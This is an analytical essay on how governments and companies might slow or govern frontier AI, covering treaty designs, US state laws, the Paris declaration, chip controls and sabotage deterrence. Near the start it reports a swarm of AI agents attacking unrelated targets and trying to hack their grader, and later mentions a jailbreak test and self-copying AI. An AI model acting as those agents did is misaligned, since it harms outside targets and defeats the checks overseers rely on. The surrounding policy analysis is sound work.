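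Amodei went further on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. There had also been an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

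1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and they can verify compliance.

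Anthropic took the first step voluntarily, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other frontier companies, which would take binding national law. The second step needs government support because some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult. Amodei names no treaty or institution for the third step. He also says that pacing does not mean halting training, so even if the plan fully succeeded, development would continue, but more slowly.

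Other company heads replied within hours, as Berkowitz reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz does not report either man asking for legislation. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked for a binding national law that would require developers to test frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. She also wanted Washington to stop sales of the most advanced chips to China. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya saw a commercial motive in Amodei's essay and read it as a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic.

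Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving themselves without human checks), and pacing of the frontier in general. He still calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Amodei therefore accepts the need for binding limits as capability rises, but he has not made American safety depend on a global treaty.

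Wagman (2026), a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, comes closer to proposing a conditional regime. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* calls for a safety pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The two countries would not need to trust each other, but each would need enough confidence that the other was also constrained.

National leaders added their own appeal on 21 September, when the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) with 22 signatures. The signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. Nobody signed for the United States or China. The call has three points:

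1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

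The third point contains most of what a conditional regime would need, including a trigger. But the leaders only want states to explore the idea, and once a model crossed a threshold, the institution's power would be to call a meeting. The leaders do not define the thresholds or say who would decide that a model had crossed one. The word "mandatory" in the first point suggests law, but they address the request to companies. They do not ask for a treaty, though their call is compatible with one.

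Altman and Amodei took their case to the UN Security Council two days later. ABC News reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) that Altman asked for international standards, fast and accurate reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and companies to share them. Amodei told the Council that the risks were global and too big for any one company. Both promised that their companies would slow down when they saw a threat, although both companies had released new models since the two men's first calls. According to this account, neither asked for a binding treaty. President Trump had told the UN the day before that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI.

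The calls show that many people in the industry and government want the ability to slow AI down. They are much weaker evidence of support for binding international rules, because a person could sign any of them and still expect national law and voluntary cooperation to be enough.

### A binding framework first, limits later

Governments that cannot yet agree on limits could still sign a binding treaty that leaves the limits for later. This kind of treaty, called a framework convention, sets an objective, general duties and institutions, and the parties then negotiate stricter and more detailed agreements, called protocols. The UN's 1992 climate convention, for instance, set the aim of stabilising greenhouse gases in the atmosphere and created a regular conference of the parties that can adopt protocols.

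José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas recommended a framework convention for AI in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024). As Scholefield and colleagues summarise the argument, a separate treaty for each problem could fragment international law, while one convention could cover safety, research, standards and the sharing of benefits. Under the convention, governments could also accept exact obligations now where they agreed and the science was clear, and general ones elsewhere.

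The form suits the threshold view quite well. States could agree now to report large training runs and admit inspectors, and leave a later protocol to set the level at which training must stop. By the time they needed that protocol, the inspectors would already have experience. The main danger is that states never agree on the protocols. Villalobos and Maas would therefore list the planned protocols in the convention, with timetables for negotiating them, and would settle verification and the institution in charge of it at the start. To attract members, they would offer access to markets and a share of AI's benefits. Another group led by Duncan Cass-Beggs has suggested nine possible protocols.

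A timetable can make governments negotiate but can't guarantee that they agree. States that join a framework convention are normally free to stay out of its protocols, so a country that objected to a limit on its own companies could sign the convention without accepting a later protocol that imposed one. The Council of Europe's AI convention is also a framework convention, and it contains no limit on capability.

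The ozone treaties followed the same order. The countries that signed the Vienna Convention of 1985 were too unsure of the science to limit any chemicals, so they committed to research. Finke doubts that AI leaves time for this, because it develops exponentially while the ozone layer thinned slowly. Finke would have states impose the restrictions in the first stage and work out how to relax them while they are in force.

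### When to lift the limits

Anyone who thinks limits become necessary at some point also has to explain when they would stop being necessary. Finke considers an agreement between China and NATO members that caps the computation used in training. Once the parties meet a certain condition, they raise the cap, possibly several times, until it no longer constrains anyone.

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. The most important is accuracy. A condition is accurate if it tracks the real danger even when companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents try to keep the limits in place. Preserving sovereignty comes second, and means leaving each state a plausible way out if its view of the risk changes. The other two are verifiability, or how clearly everyone can see that the parties have met the condition, and precedent in earlier treaties. This order depends on the assumption that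 governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so that ending the limits takes everyone's consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal by one state after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
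| No harmful AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition that the parties specify later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades are Finke's own qualitative judgements, and some look generous. Incidents are easy to count, but a period without them under strict limits is weak evidence of what would happen if the limits were lifted, and somebody who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose. One database counted 370 AI incidents in 2025, so a literal requirement of no incidents might keep the limits in place forever. A single global project would remove competitive pressure, but it might require unprecedented cooperation, and a state whose participation the treaty required could keep the limits in force by staying out.

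Preparedness, which covers both research on AI safety and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, but it's also among the hardest to put into words. In a test Finke cites, people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers to ten requests, and nobody succeeded with all ten. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people did within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have relaxed the limits too early.

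Since no single condition does well on every criterion, Finke combines three of them. The limits would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. The parties would have to approve these conditions, because some governments worry more about AI than others and might find an independent body too strict or too lax. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the limits by two years or end them. Any party could also leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

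Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre for them. A party that sees this and gives notice should be free to respond before the outsider can overtake it. The fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt data centre takes 12 months, but builders have completed a frontier facility in about four, and Finke uses the shorter figure. Roughly a quarter of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had a notice period that short or shorter.

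On this reasoning, the right notice period depends on the speed of construction. Four months is too long if builders get faster or the outsider already has a suitable building. If the parties can see chips moving and stop them, they may not need a right to withdraw. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

The five-year term is harder to reconcile with the threshold view. Under Finke's text, the limits would apparently lapse if the parties could agree neither on conditions nor on an extension. A government that wanted to resume development could then simply refuse to agree for five years, even if the danger had grown. Making the limits continue by default would prevent this, but fewer governments might join. Someone who thinks a regime is necessary above a certain capability should probably accept that risk, because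 otherwise the limits could end after five years regardless of the evidence of danger.

### Recognising the threshold in time

Supporters of an immediate ban object that developers may pass the threshold before anyone agrees that they have reached it. Part of the problem is that small changes in the wording of a test can alter a model's score considerably, and nobody can list every dangerous capability in advance. Finke suggests that a treaty could restrict AI that copies itself without help, does a large share of today's intellectual work or carries out cyberattacks at a certain level. But nobody has yet defined such levels in a way that developers couldn't evade by staying just below them on paper.

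Politics adds further delay. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello, and describes AI as moving at lightning pace. Developers also have billions of dollars at stake in arguing that their newest model is still below the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues concede that people may respond only once AI has done concrete harm. The July signatories asked only for tools, even though they already thought that AI research might soon be automated, which many people would count as crossing the threshold.

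Advocates of a conditional regime reply that the first duties can be tied to something inspectors can measure early, which is why Scholefield and colleagues begin with computation. A compute threshold can trigger an examination before a model becomes dangerous, and the institutes can change the threshold without renegotiating the treaty. Some researchers want the institutes to change it every couple of months to keep up with better training methods.

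They can also agree on the warning signs and the response in advance, as Wagman proposes, so that governments argue about them before a crisis. Scholefield and colleagues would start with compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, which could build support for stronger measures. How well this works depends on what happens when the signs appear. An institution that merely convenes states when AI crosses a threshold, as in the leaders' call of 21 September, would start the argument just when states need to act. A treaty that stopped work first and convened governments afterwards would answer the objection much better.

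The strongest reply is to put the burden of proof on the developer. If work above the compute threshold could continue only once the institutes were convinced it was safe, a dispute about whether a model had become dangerous would be a reason to pause. But nobody can yet show that work on the most capable models is safe, so such a rule might immediately stop most work at the frontier. This would be much like the ban that supporters of a conditional regime hoped to avoid, and how much it differed would depend largely on how high the institutes set the threshold.

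## The view that national law and voluntary cooperation can do the job

Many people who take the dangers of advanced AI seriously doubt that a central treaty is necessary. They expect safety to come from many smaller arrangements with no central authority: national and state laws, technical standards, government testing institutes, company commitments, and agreements among willing states. They think these arrangements can reach every developer that matters, and sooner than a treaty could.

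### Many institutions instead of one

Political scientists call a patchwork of loosely linked institutions a regime complex. Robert Keohane and David Victor applied the term to climate change in a 2011 paper, arguing that governments' interests differed too much for one comprehensive regime and that a regime complex could fit different problems better and adapt more easily.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects AI governance to develop in the same way. The climate complex includes treaties, a scientific panel, funds for poorer countries, development banks, clubs of large economies and a coalition of cities, and none of them has authority over the rest. The paper gives three reasons why this suits AI:

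- Governments have to make progress on several fronts at once, such as understanding the science, widening access and limiting military uses, and different institutions can specialise in each.
- Membership can vary with the problem. Some matters call for the whole UN, others for a few countries with the relevant technology, and others for companies at the table.
- Work can begin without a treaty, through declarations and shared norms that governments revise as the technology changes.

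The Centre on Regulation in Europe's *Global Governance of Digital Economy* (2024) likewise holds that AI has too many dimensions for a unified regime. That is plausible for AI as a whole, since an agency that understands biased hiring software may know nothing about autonomous weapons. It is less convincing for frontier training, which is one activity that a few companies carry out with similar equipment.

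The argument that global agreements take too long has better evidence. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) point out in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that the Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 percent. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to achieve a 38 percent cut, and frontier AI changes a great deal in that time.

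These arguments mostly show that a treaty would be slow or hard to get, not that the patchwork would be enough without one. The Carnegie Endowment doesn't claim that it would, and expects some commitments to become binding law eventually. A regime complex can also contain treaties, as the climate one does. So someone could accept everything in the Carnegie paper and still think the complex needs a binding agreement on frontier AI.

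### The case for a central institution

Cihon and colleagues weighed centralisation against fragmentation before frontier AI had become a major diplomatic subject. By centralisation they mean putting a set of AI issues under a single global body, which can be done to varying degrees. Their main argument for it is that such a body would have political power. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has so much authority that drafters of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental agreements have no comparable authority above them and have sometimes worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this.

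A single body would also cost less to take part in. When many organisations work on AI, poorer states and civil society groups cannot send experts to every meeting, and each organisation has to hire its own machine-learning specialists, who are scarce. The Carnegie Endowment adds that a regime complex lets dissatisfied states move to a friendlier forum or set up a rival one. It considers this especially likely between the United States and China.

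Cihon and colleagues warn that a central body may be brittle. Lobbyists need to influence only one institution, although powerful actors can also dominate a scattered system by sending delegates everywhere. A central body that failed publicly could discredit later, better proposals, and one that survived but was ineffective could block them. It is also especially hard to combine strict rules with wide membership in a central body that is meant to be powerful.

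Cihon and colleagues do not firmly take either side. They think a well-designed body with a coherent mandate could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. For now, they recommend watching whether the scattered institutions organise themselves.

One supposed advantage of fragmentation, that it has no single point of failure, exists only where institutions duplicate each other. If one body tests models for help with biological weapons and another handles cyberattacks, neither can take over when the other fails. If each covers a different group of countries, a developer in a country that none of them covers faces no check. How much that gap matters depends on how far one developer's failure can spread.

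### How national rules reach foreign developers

A government can regulate foreign companies by setting conditions for access to its market. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The developer of a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP must evaluate the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to withdraw a model.

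Companies often follow EU law everywhere because running a separate version for Europe would cost more, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. The effect should be strongest for rules about training, because a developer usually trains a model once for all its markets. A developer can more easily limit its response to a rule about use to Europe, by switching off a feature there. Control over market access gives a government much less influence over a model that a company never sells, and a developer that keeps its strongest system for its own research may be running the greatest risk of losing control of it.

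American states have more direct power over the developers because so many of them are based there. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California. The state's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and places its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, which partly fills the gap left by rules on sale. The law protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general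 can seek up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it too requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. California, by contrast, relies mostly on companies to report on themselves.

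The EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue up to $600 million. A $1 million fine in California would be 0.005 percent of that developer's revenue, which is too little to deter a company that expects to gain from breaking the rules. The state laws probably work more through publicity, lawsuits and reputational risk than through fines. None of the three states requires developers to get a licence before training a more capable model.

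National laws are easier to amend than treaties, which helps keep them current but can also weaken them. The European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025, and they were in force by 27 July 2026. As the National Law Review explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment banned apps that create fake nude images, with effect from 2 December. It also postponed the duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties are separate from those on frontier models, but the delay shows how quickly a legislature can loosen a rule that industry finds burdensome.

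Congress could also override state laws. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The bill would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A good federal law could be an improvement because it would cover the whole country, so a company could not escape it by moving to Texas, but a weak one would remove the rules that now apply most directly to the leading developers.

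Technical standards can spread rules across countries without legislation. If testers in several countries use the same method, a developer can prepare one set of evidence for all of them, and lawmakers can later refer to the standard instead of writing their own. But countries that agree on how to measure a danger may still disagree about how much of it is acceptable.

Liability can also extend to products made abroad. A revised EU directive on defective products covers software sold from 9 December 2026, and lets an injured person claim against the importer or EU representative when the maker is outside the EU. The prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to be careful even where regulators have not foreseen a particular danger. This incentive is much weaker for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay for harm many times greater than its assets, and there would be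 nobody to compensate if everyone died.

### The Paris declaration

The best recent example of voluntary cooperation is the declaration from a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), named Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with four civil society groups and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The version on the Dutch government's website a day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It omitted Japan's Sakana AI, leaving nine companies, and added the word "verification" to its list of urgent priorities.

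The signatories commit themselves in three areas:

- **Evaluation.** They will build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, covering both misuse and loss of control. They will publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and create a shared public repository.
- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They will install mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise that the law should clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.
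- **Warning.** Governments and companies will share timely information about serious incidents and agree on how to classify them. Governments will give whistleblowers secure channels and protection from retaliation.

The shutdown promise is the most substantial. California's legislature passed a similar requirement in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The promise also covers internal models, which the rules on market access largely miss. But the declaration does not specify when a developer must use its shutdown mechanism. It sets no risk limit or deadline, assigns nobody to check compliance, and contains no sanctions. The signatories agree only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power.

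The pledge may have more effect when combined with national law. Its signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised, so the promise means most where such standards exist. In the three EU countries that signed, the AI Act already imposes legal duties. In California, SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. If OpenAI or Anthropic wrote the shutdown promise into that framework, a diplomatic pledge without sanctions would become enforceable in an American court. However, companies can revise their frameworks, and they may not keep such pledges under competitive pressure.

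### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to extend this kind of cooperation to the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes members will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit that November. On 30 November 2026 he set out four principles, recorded in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good ends, such as science and medicine, and be kept from bad actors.

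Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered the institute's expertise to other governments and to developers. In evidence to MPs, published by committee member Liam Byrne in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the companies. According to Byrne, Burnham wants to start with principles because they would begin a conversation about "global guardrails" in which everyone was "talking the same language".

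Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham, when asked about a dedicated AI bill, indicated that common international principles should come first. One reasonable argument for this order is that frontier developers work in many countries, and a law that Britain wrote alone might conflict with the rules that others adopt. Britain may also have more influence by convening an agreement than by acting as one more regulator.

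Holding the summit before legislating nevertheless gives up much of the speed that makes national law attractive. The summit is almost a year away, and the government has no timetable for a bill after it. Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to introduce safeguards sooner. In a letter he read to MPs, the AI Security Institute warned, with much uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. If that is right, spending a year on shared vocabulary is a long delay.

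Two parliamentary committees had asked for more domestic regulation. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for immediate action, mainly because of harms such as discrimination and invasions of privacy. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) dealt with frontier AI directly. It lists what British rules lack, including legal powers to access models, compulsory incident reporting, controls on training and internal use, and a "power to stop". Britain could fill these gaps for developers on its own territory, including Google DeepMind, without waiting for the G20.

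The British government has also been slow to settle its own position. As of September, it had not signed the Finnish-led call for mandatory testing before release, according to *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026). In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

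### Who is left out

The main objection to all these arrangements is that they bind only the willing. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("Coalition of the Willing" for AI, 2026), an article on the British plan by the Greek news site Enikos, relays a Politico report and explains that the Compact has to accommodate American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies. G20 agreements create no legal obligations, so even a compact that the United States and China both accepted would depend on what they did at home.

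American absence from an international agreement matters less than it first appears, because state law still covers the leading American companies. But states can't inspect a secret federal project, and Congress can override state law. China also has strict, binding AI rules. The Carnegie Endowment attributes them mainly to the government's wish to control information, so they are not evidence that Chinese regulators would stop a company from training a dangerous model.

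Supporters of national law reply that good laws in a few countries may be enough, and that the world needs these much more than a treaty signed by every country. The Carnegie Endowment notes that only a handful of countries develop advanced AI systems and the chips they need. If the United States, China and perhaps a few others each regulated their own developers well, the other 180 or so states would have no frontier AI to regulate. Each government also has a selfish reason to act, since a system that escaped control in its own country would probably do damage there first.

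The reply shows that a regime need not be universal from the start, but the few jurisdictions that matter include the United States and China, the two least willing to accept outside limits. Each would have to regulate strictly without assurance that the other was doing the same. More jurisdictions may also come to matter as training becomes cheaper, or as people in other countries modify models whose parameters anyone can download.

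Governments could use trade to put pressure on countries that don't join a shared regime. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose extending standards, licensing and liability to the global level through an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Certified countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified ones, and could deny them specialised chips. This would preserve national regulation and give holdouts a reason to join, without requiring every state to sign first. It would work best against a country that depended on its trading partners more than they depended on it. China has a huge domestic market, and the Carnegie Endowment warns that strict Western conditions on access to AI could push other countries to turn to China as a supplier instead.

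## The view that a national lead or deterrence can take a treaty's place

Trade pressure of this kind works only if the states behind it are strong enough to make others comply. Some people think such strength could replace a treaty. A country far enough ahead could take the time to develop AI carefully, whatever others did. A country that controlled the supply of advanced chips could decide who else developed AI and on what terms. And countries able to wreck each other's projects might all hold back, much as nuclear powers do.

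### A lead as room for caution

In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump rejected international control of AI, calling it a "globalist scheme". One of his reasons was that people exaggerate the danger. He said that those who now expect AI to kill everyone had once expected global warming to do so within 12 years, as Borenstein (2026) reports in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. He was referring to a 2018 UN climate report, which put the world 12 years away from 1.5 degrees Celsius of warming and did not predict that everyone would die.

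Trump also gave economic and strategic reasons for rejecting international regulation. According to Kovac's *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (2026), he said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution" and argued that whoever masters the technology first wins. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that the United States would monitor AI through its Department of Justice and keep leading "safely and responsibly". Trump also announced that his government would now call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", according to AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026), so American officials who use the term may be referring to ordinary AI systems such as chatbots.

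A year before the speech, American officials had already told the UN that countries should control their own AI policies and work with like-minded nations, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. Trump does not reject all regulation, however. Before a visit by President Xi Jinping, he said he wanted rules under which American companies "can continue to lead", according to The Morung Express' *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump*.

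None of this is an argument that a national lead makes AI safer. Roytburg (2026) notes in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Trump had called the existential threat a "hoax" on social media shortly before, and anyone who believes that doesn't need such an argument. The more developed versions of the argument come from people who take the danger seriously.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for a national lead in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In a passage quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), he predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world will be at stake. On this view, a comfortable lead would protect democracies from their rivals and give them time to get safety right. Also in 2024, Dario Amodei proposed that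 a coalition of democracies build powerful AI before authoritarian states could. He still wants democracies to stay ahead, but in his essays of September and November 2026 he also calls for legal limits on the pace of development and for coordination with China where possible.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the call to race. The first is that developers can soon build AI that matches the best humans at every mental task. The second is that whoever controls it while rivals do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. The third is that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage. The fourth is that somebody else is racing or soon will be.

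Critics of this view object that a country gets ahead by putting speed before care, so it takes on extra risk to gain time for caution. It also gives its rivals a reason to speed up, which can shrink the lead it hoped to use. They also doubt that the first country to build advanced AI could dominate the rest. If it couldn't, coming second would be much less frightening, and so would waiting.

Even an existing lead may be too short. A leader can pause for only about as long as its rivals need to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would have needed about six months in 2025, while Amodei thinks it might take an extra year or two of research to greatly reduce the risk. On those figures, the lead would run out before the research was finished.

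A national lead also does not stop companies within the leading country from competing with each other. If OpenAI used America's lead to proceed more cautiously, Anthropic or Google could use the same months to overtake it. The government would have to make all of them slow down together, which would require the kind of binding national law that Trump fears would stifle growth.

Theft could also erase a lead. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites a five-level scale of AI model security from the research organisation RAND. At the time, no company had reached the third level, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Only the top two levels are meant to keep out a determined foreign state.

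The argument still has some merit, because a country with no close rival has less reason to cut corners on safety. But it holds only if the lead is long and secure, and if the government that controls it is willing to use it to make AI safer.

### Chips as leverage

A country can extend its lead in AI by slowing others. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in data centres abroad. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Its control over the chips therefore gives the United States some control over how foreign data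 centres use them.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. The delay would help the United States stay ahead, but it would not make Moonshot more careful. A company short of computing power might even cut its safety tests first. To influence how a rival develops AI, the supplier has to offer chips in return for better conduct.

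Belfield proposes an exchange of this kind, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty restricts members from exporting nuclear material to states that do not comply with international safeguards. Belfield's version for AI has three parts:

- Each government regulates frontier training at home, at first by requiring notice and a risk assessment, and perhaps later by approving each training run in advance.
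- An International AI Agency sets common safeguards and checks that governments apply them.
- Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members sell large quantities of state-of-the-art chips only to states that the agency has found compliant. A state that loses access can regain it by complying.

Belfield gives two reasons why this could work. First, very few companies make the essential equipment. Many steps in the supply chain have one to three suppliers, all in the United States or friendly countries, whereas each item on the international control list for nuclear exports has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Second, chips go out of date so fast that a state can't stockpile them and then ignore the rules.

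The agreement would begin with a register of chips, which might require reports from as few as six companies. Auditors would then check the supply chain at random, and whoever last held a missing chip would be responsible for it. Later chips would have built-in controls. The time a chip took to respond to a coded signal could show roughly where it was. A chip could also be designed to stop working unless it kept receiving an authorisation, or to block large training runs that several governments had not approved.

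Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and efforts to build rival chip industries, and that states without access might resent the agreement as an unfair privilege for states that have it. The scheme also assumes that better AI will keep requiring more computation. If better training methods let developers do without the newest chips, the threat to withhold them would be much less effective.

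The proposal is weakest against China, the rival that most worries American policymakers. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of mutual hostility, Chinese objections to the export controls and fear of espionage. The prospect of buying chips again would give China a reason to comply, which the present controls don't, but only if Beijing believed the United States would sell them. The scheme seems more likely to work on countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many advanced chips and had no effective rules on frontier AI when Belfield wrote.

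Belfield's fourth institution combines control over chips with a lead in AI. The United States, its allies and the main AI companies would build frontier models in a joint project, perhaps organised like the programme that produced the F-35 fighter. The project would start with one pilot model and then grow. If it went well, the remaining company and national projects would join it, and chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to the joint project.

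This would deal with two problems that a purely national lead leaves unsolved. Companies in the project would no longer race each other, and a project with most of the world's chips and talent could probably take more time over safety. Belfield ranks it above both private and national projects for legitimacy, safety and avoiding misuse, but second to a national project for security and last for feasibility.

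Allies would probably not have a vote, since Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions after consulting them. Their main power would be to leave and take their chip factories, researchers or energy with them. Belfield considers this a real check on reckless decisions. But it is fairly blunt, and Asian allies that depend on American protection from China might hesitate to use it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

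According to Belfield, a state that expects to lose the race has three options: accept the winner's dominance, reach an agreement or threaten force. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang built a strategy on the third option. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack each other because the victim could destroy the attacker in return.

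*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument that every major power has a reason to stop a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeds. A state that alone had superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. Russia would not rely on an American promise to use such a system peacefully. If the developer lost control of it, other countries would be in danger too.

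States also have the means to sabotage a rival's AI project. Frontier data centres are expensive, hard to hide and too large and hot to bury easily. Most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could hold up the supply of chips for months or years. An attacker might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, then escalate to overt cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each side is meant to hold back because it expects its rivals to stop any bid for dominance before it succeeds.

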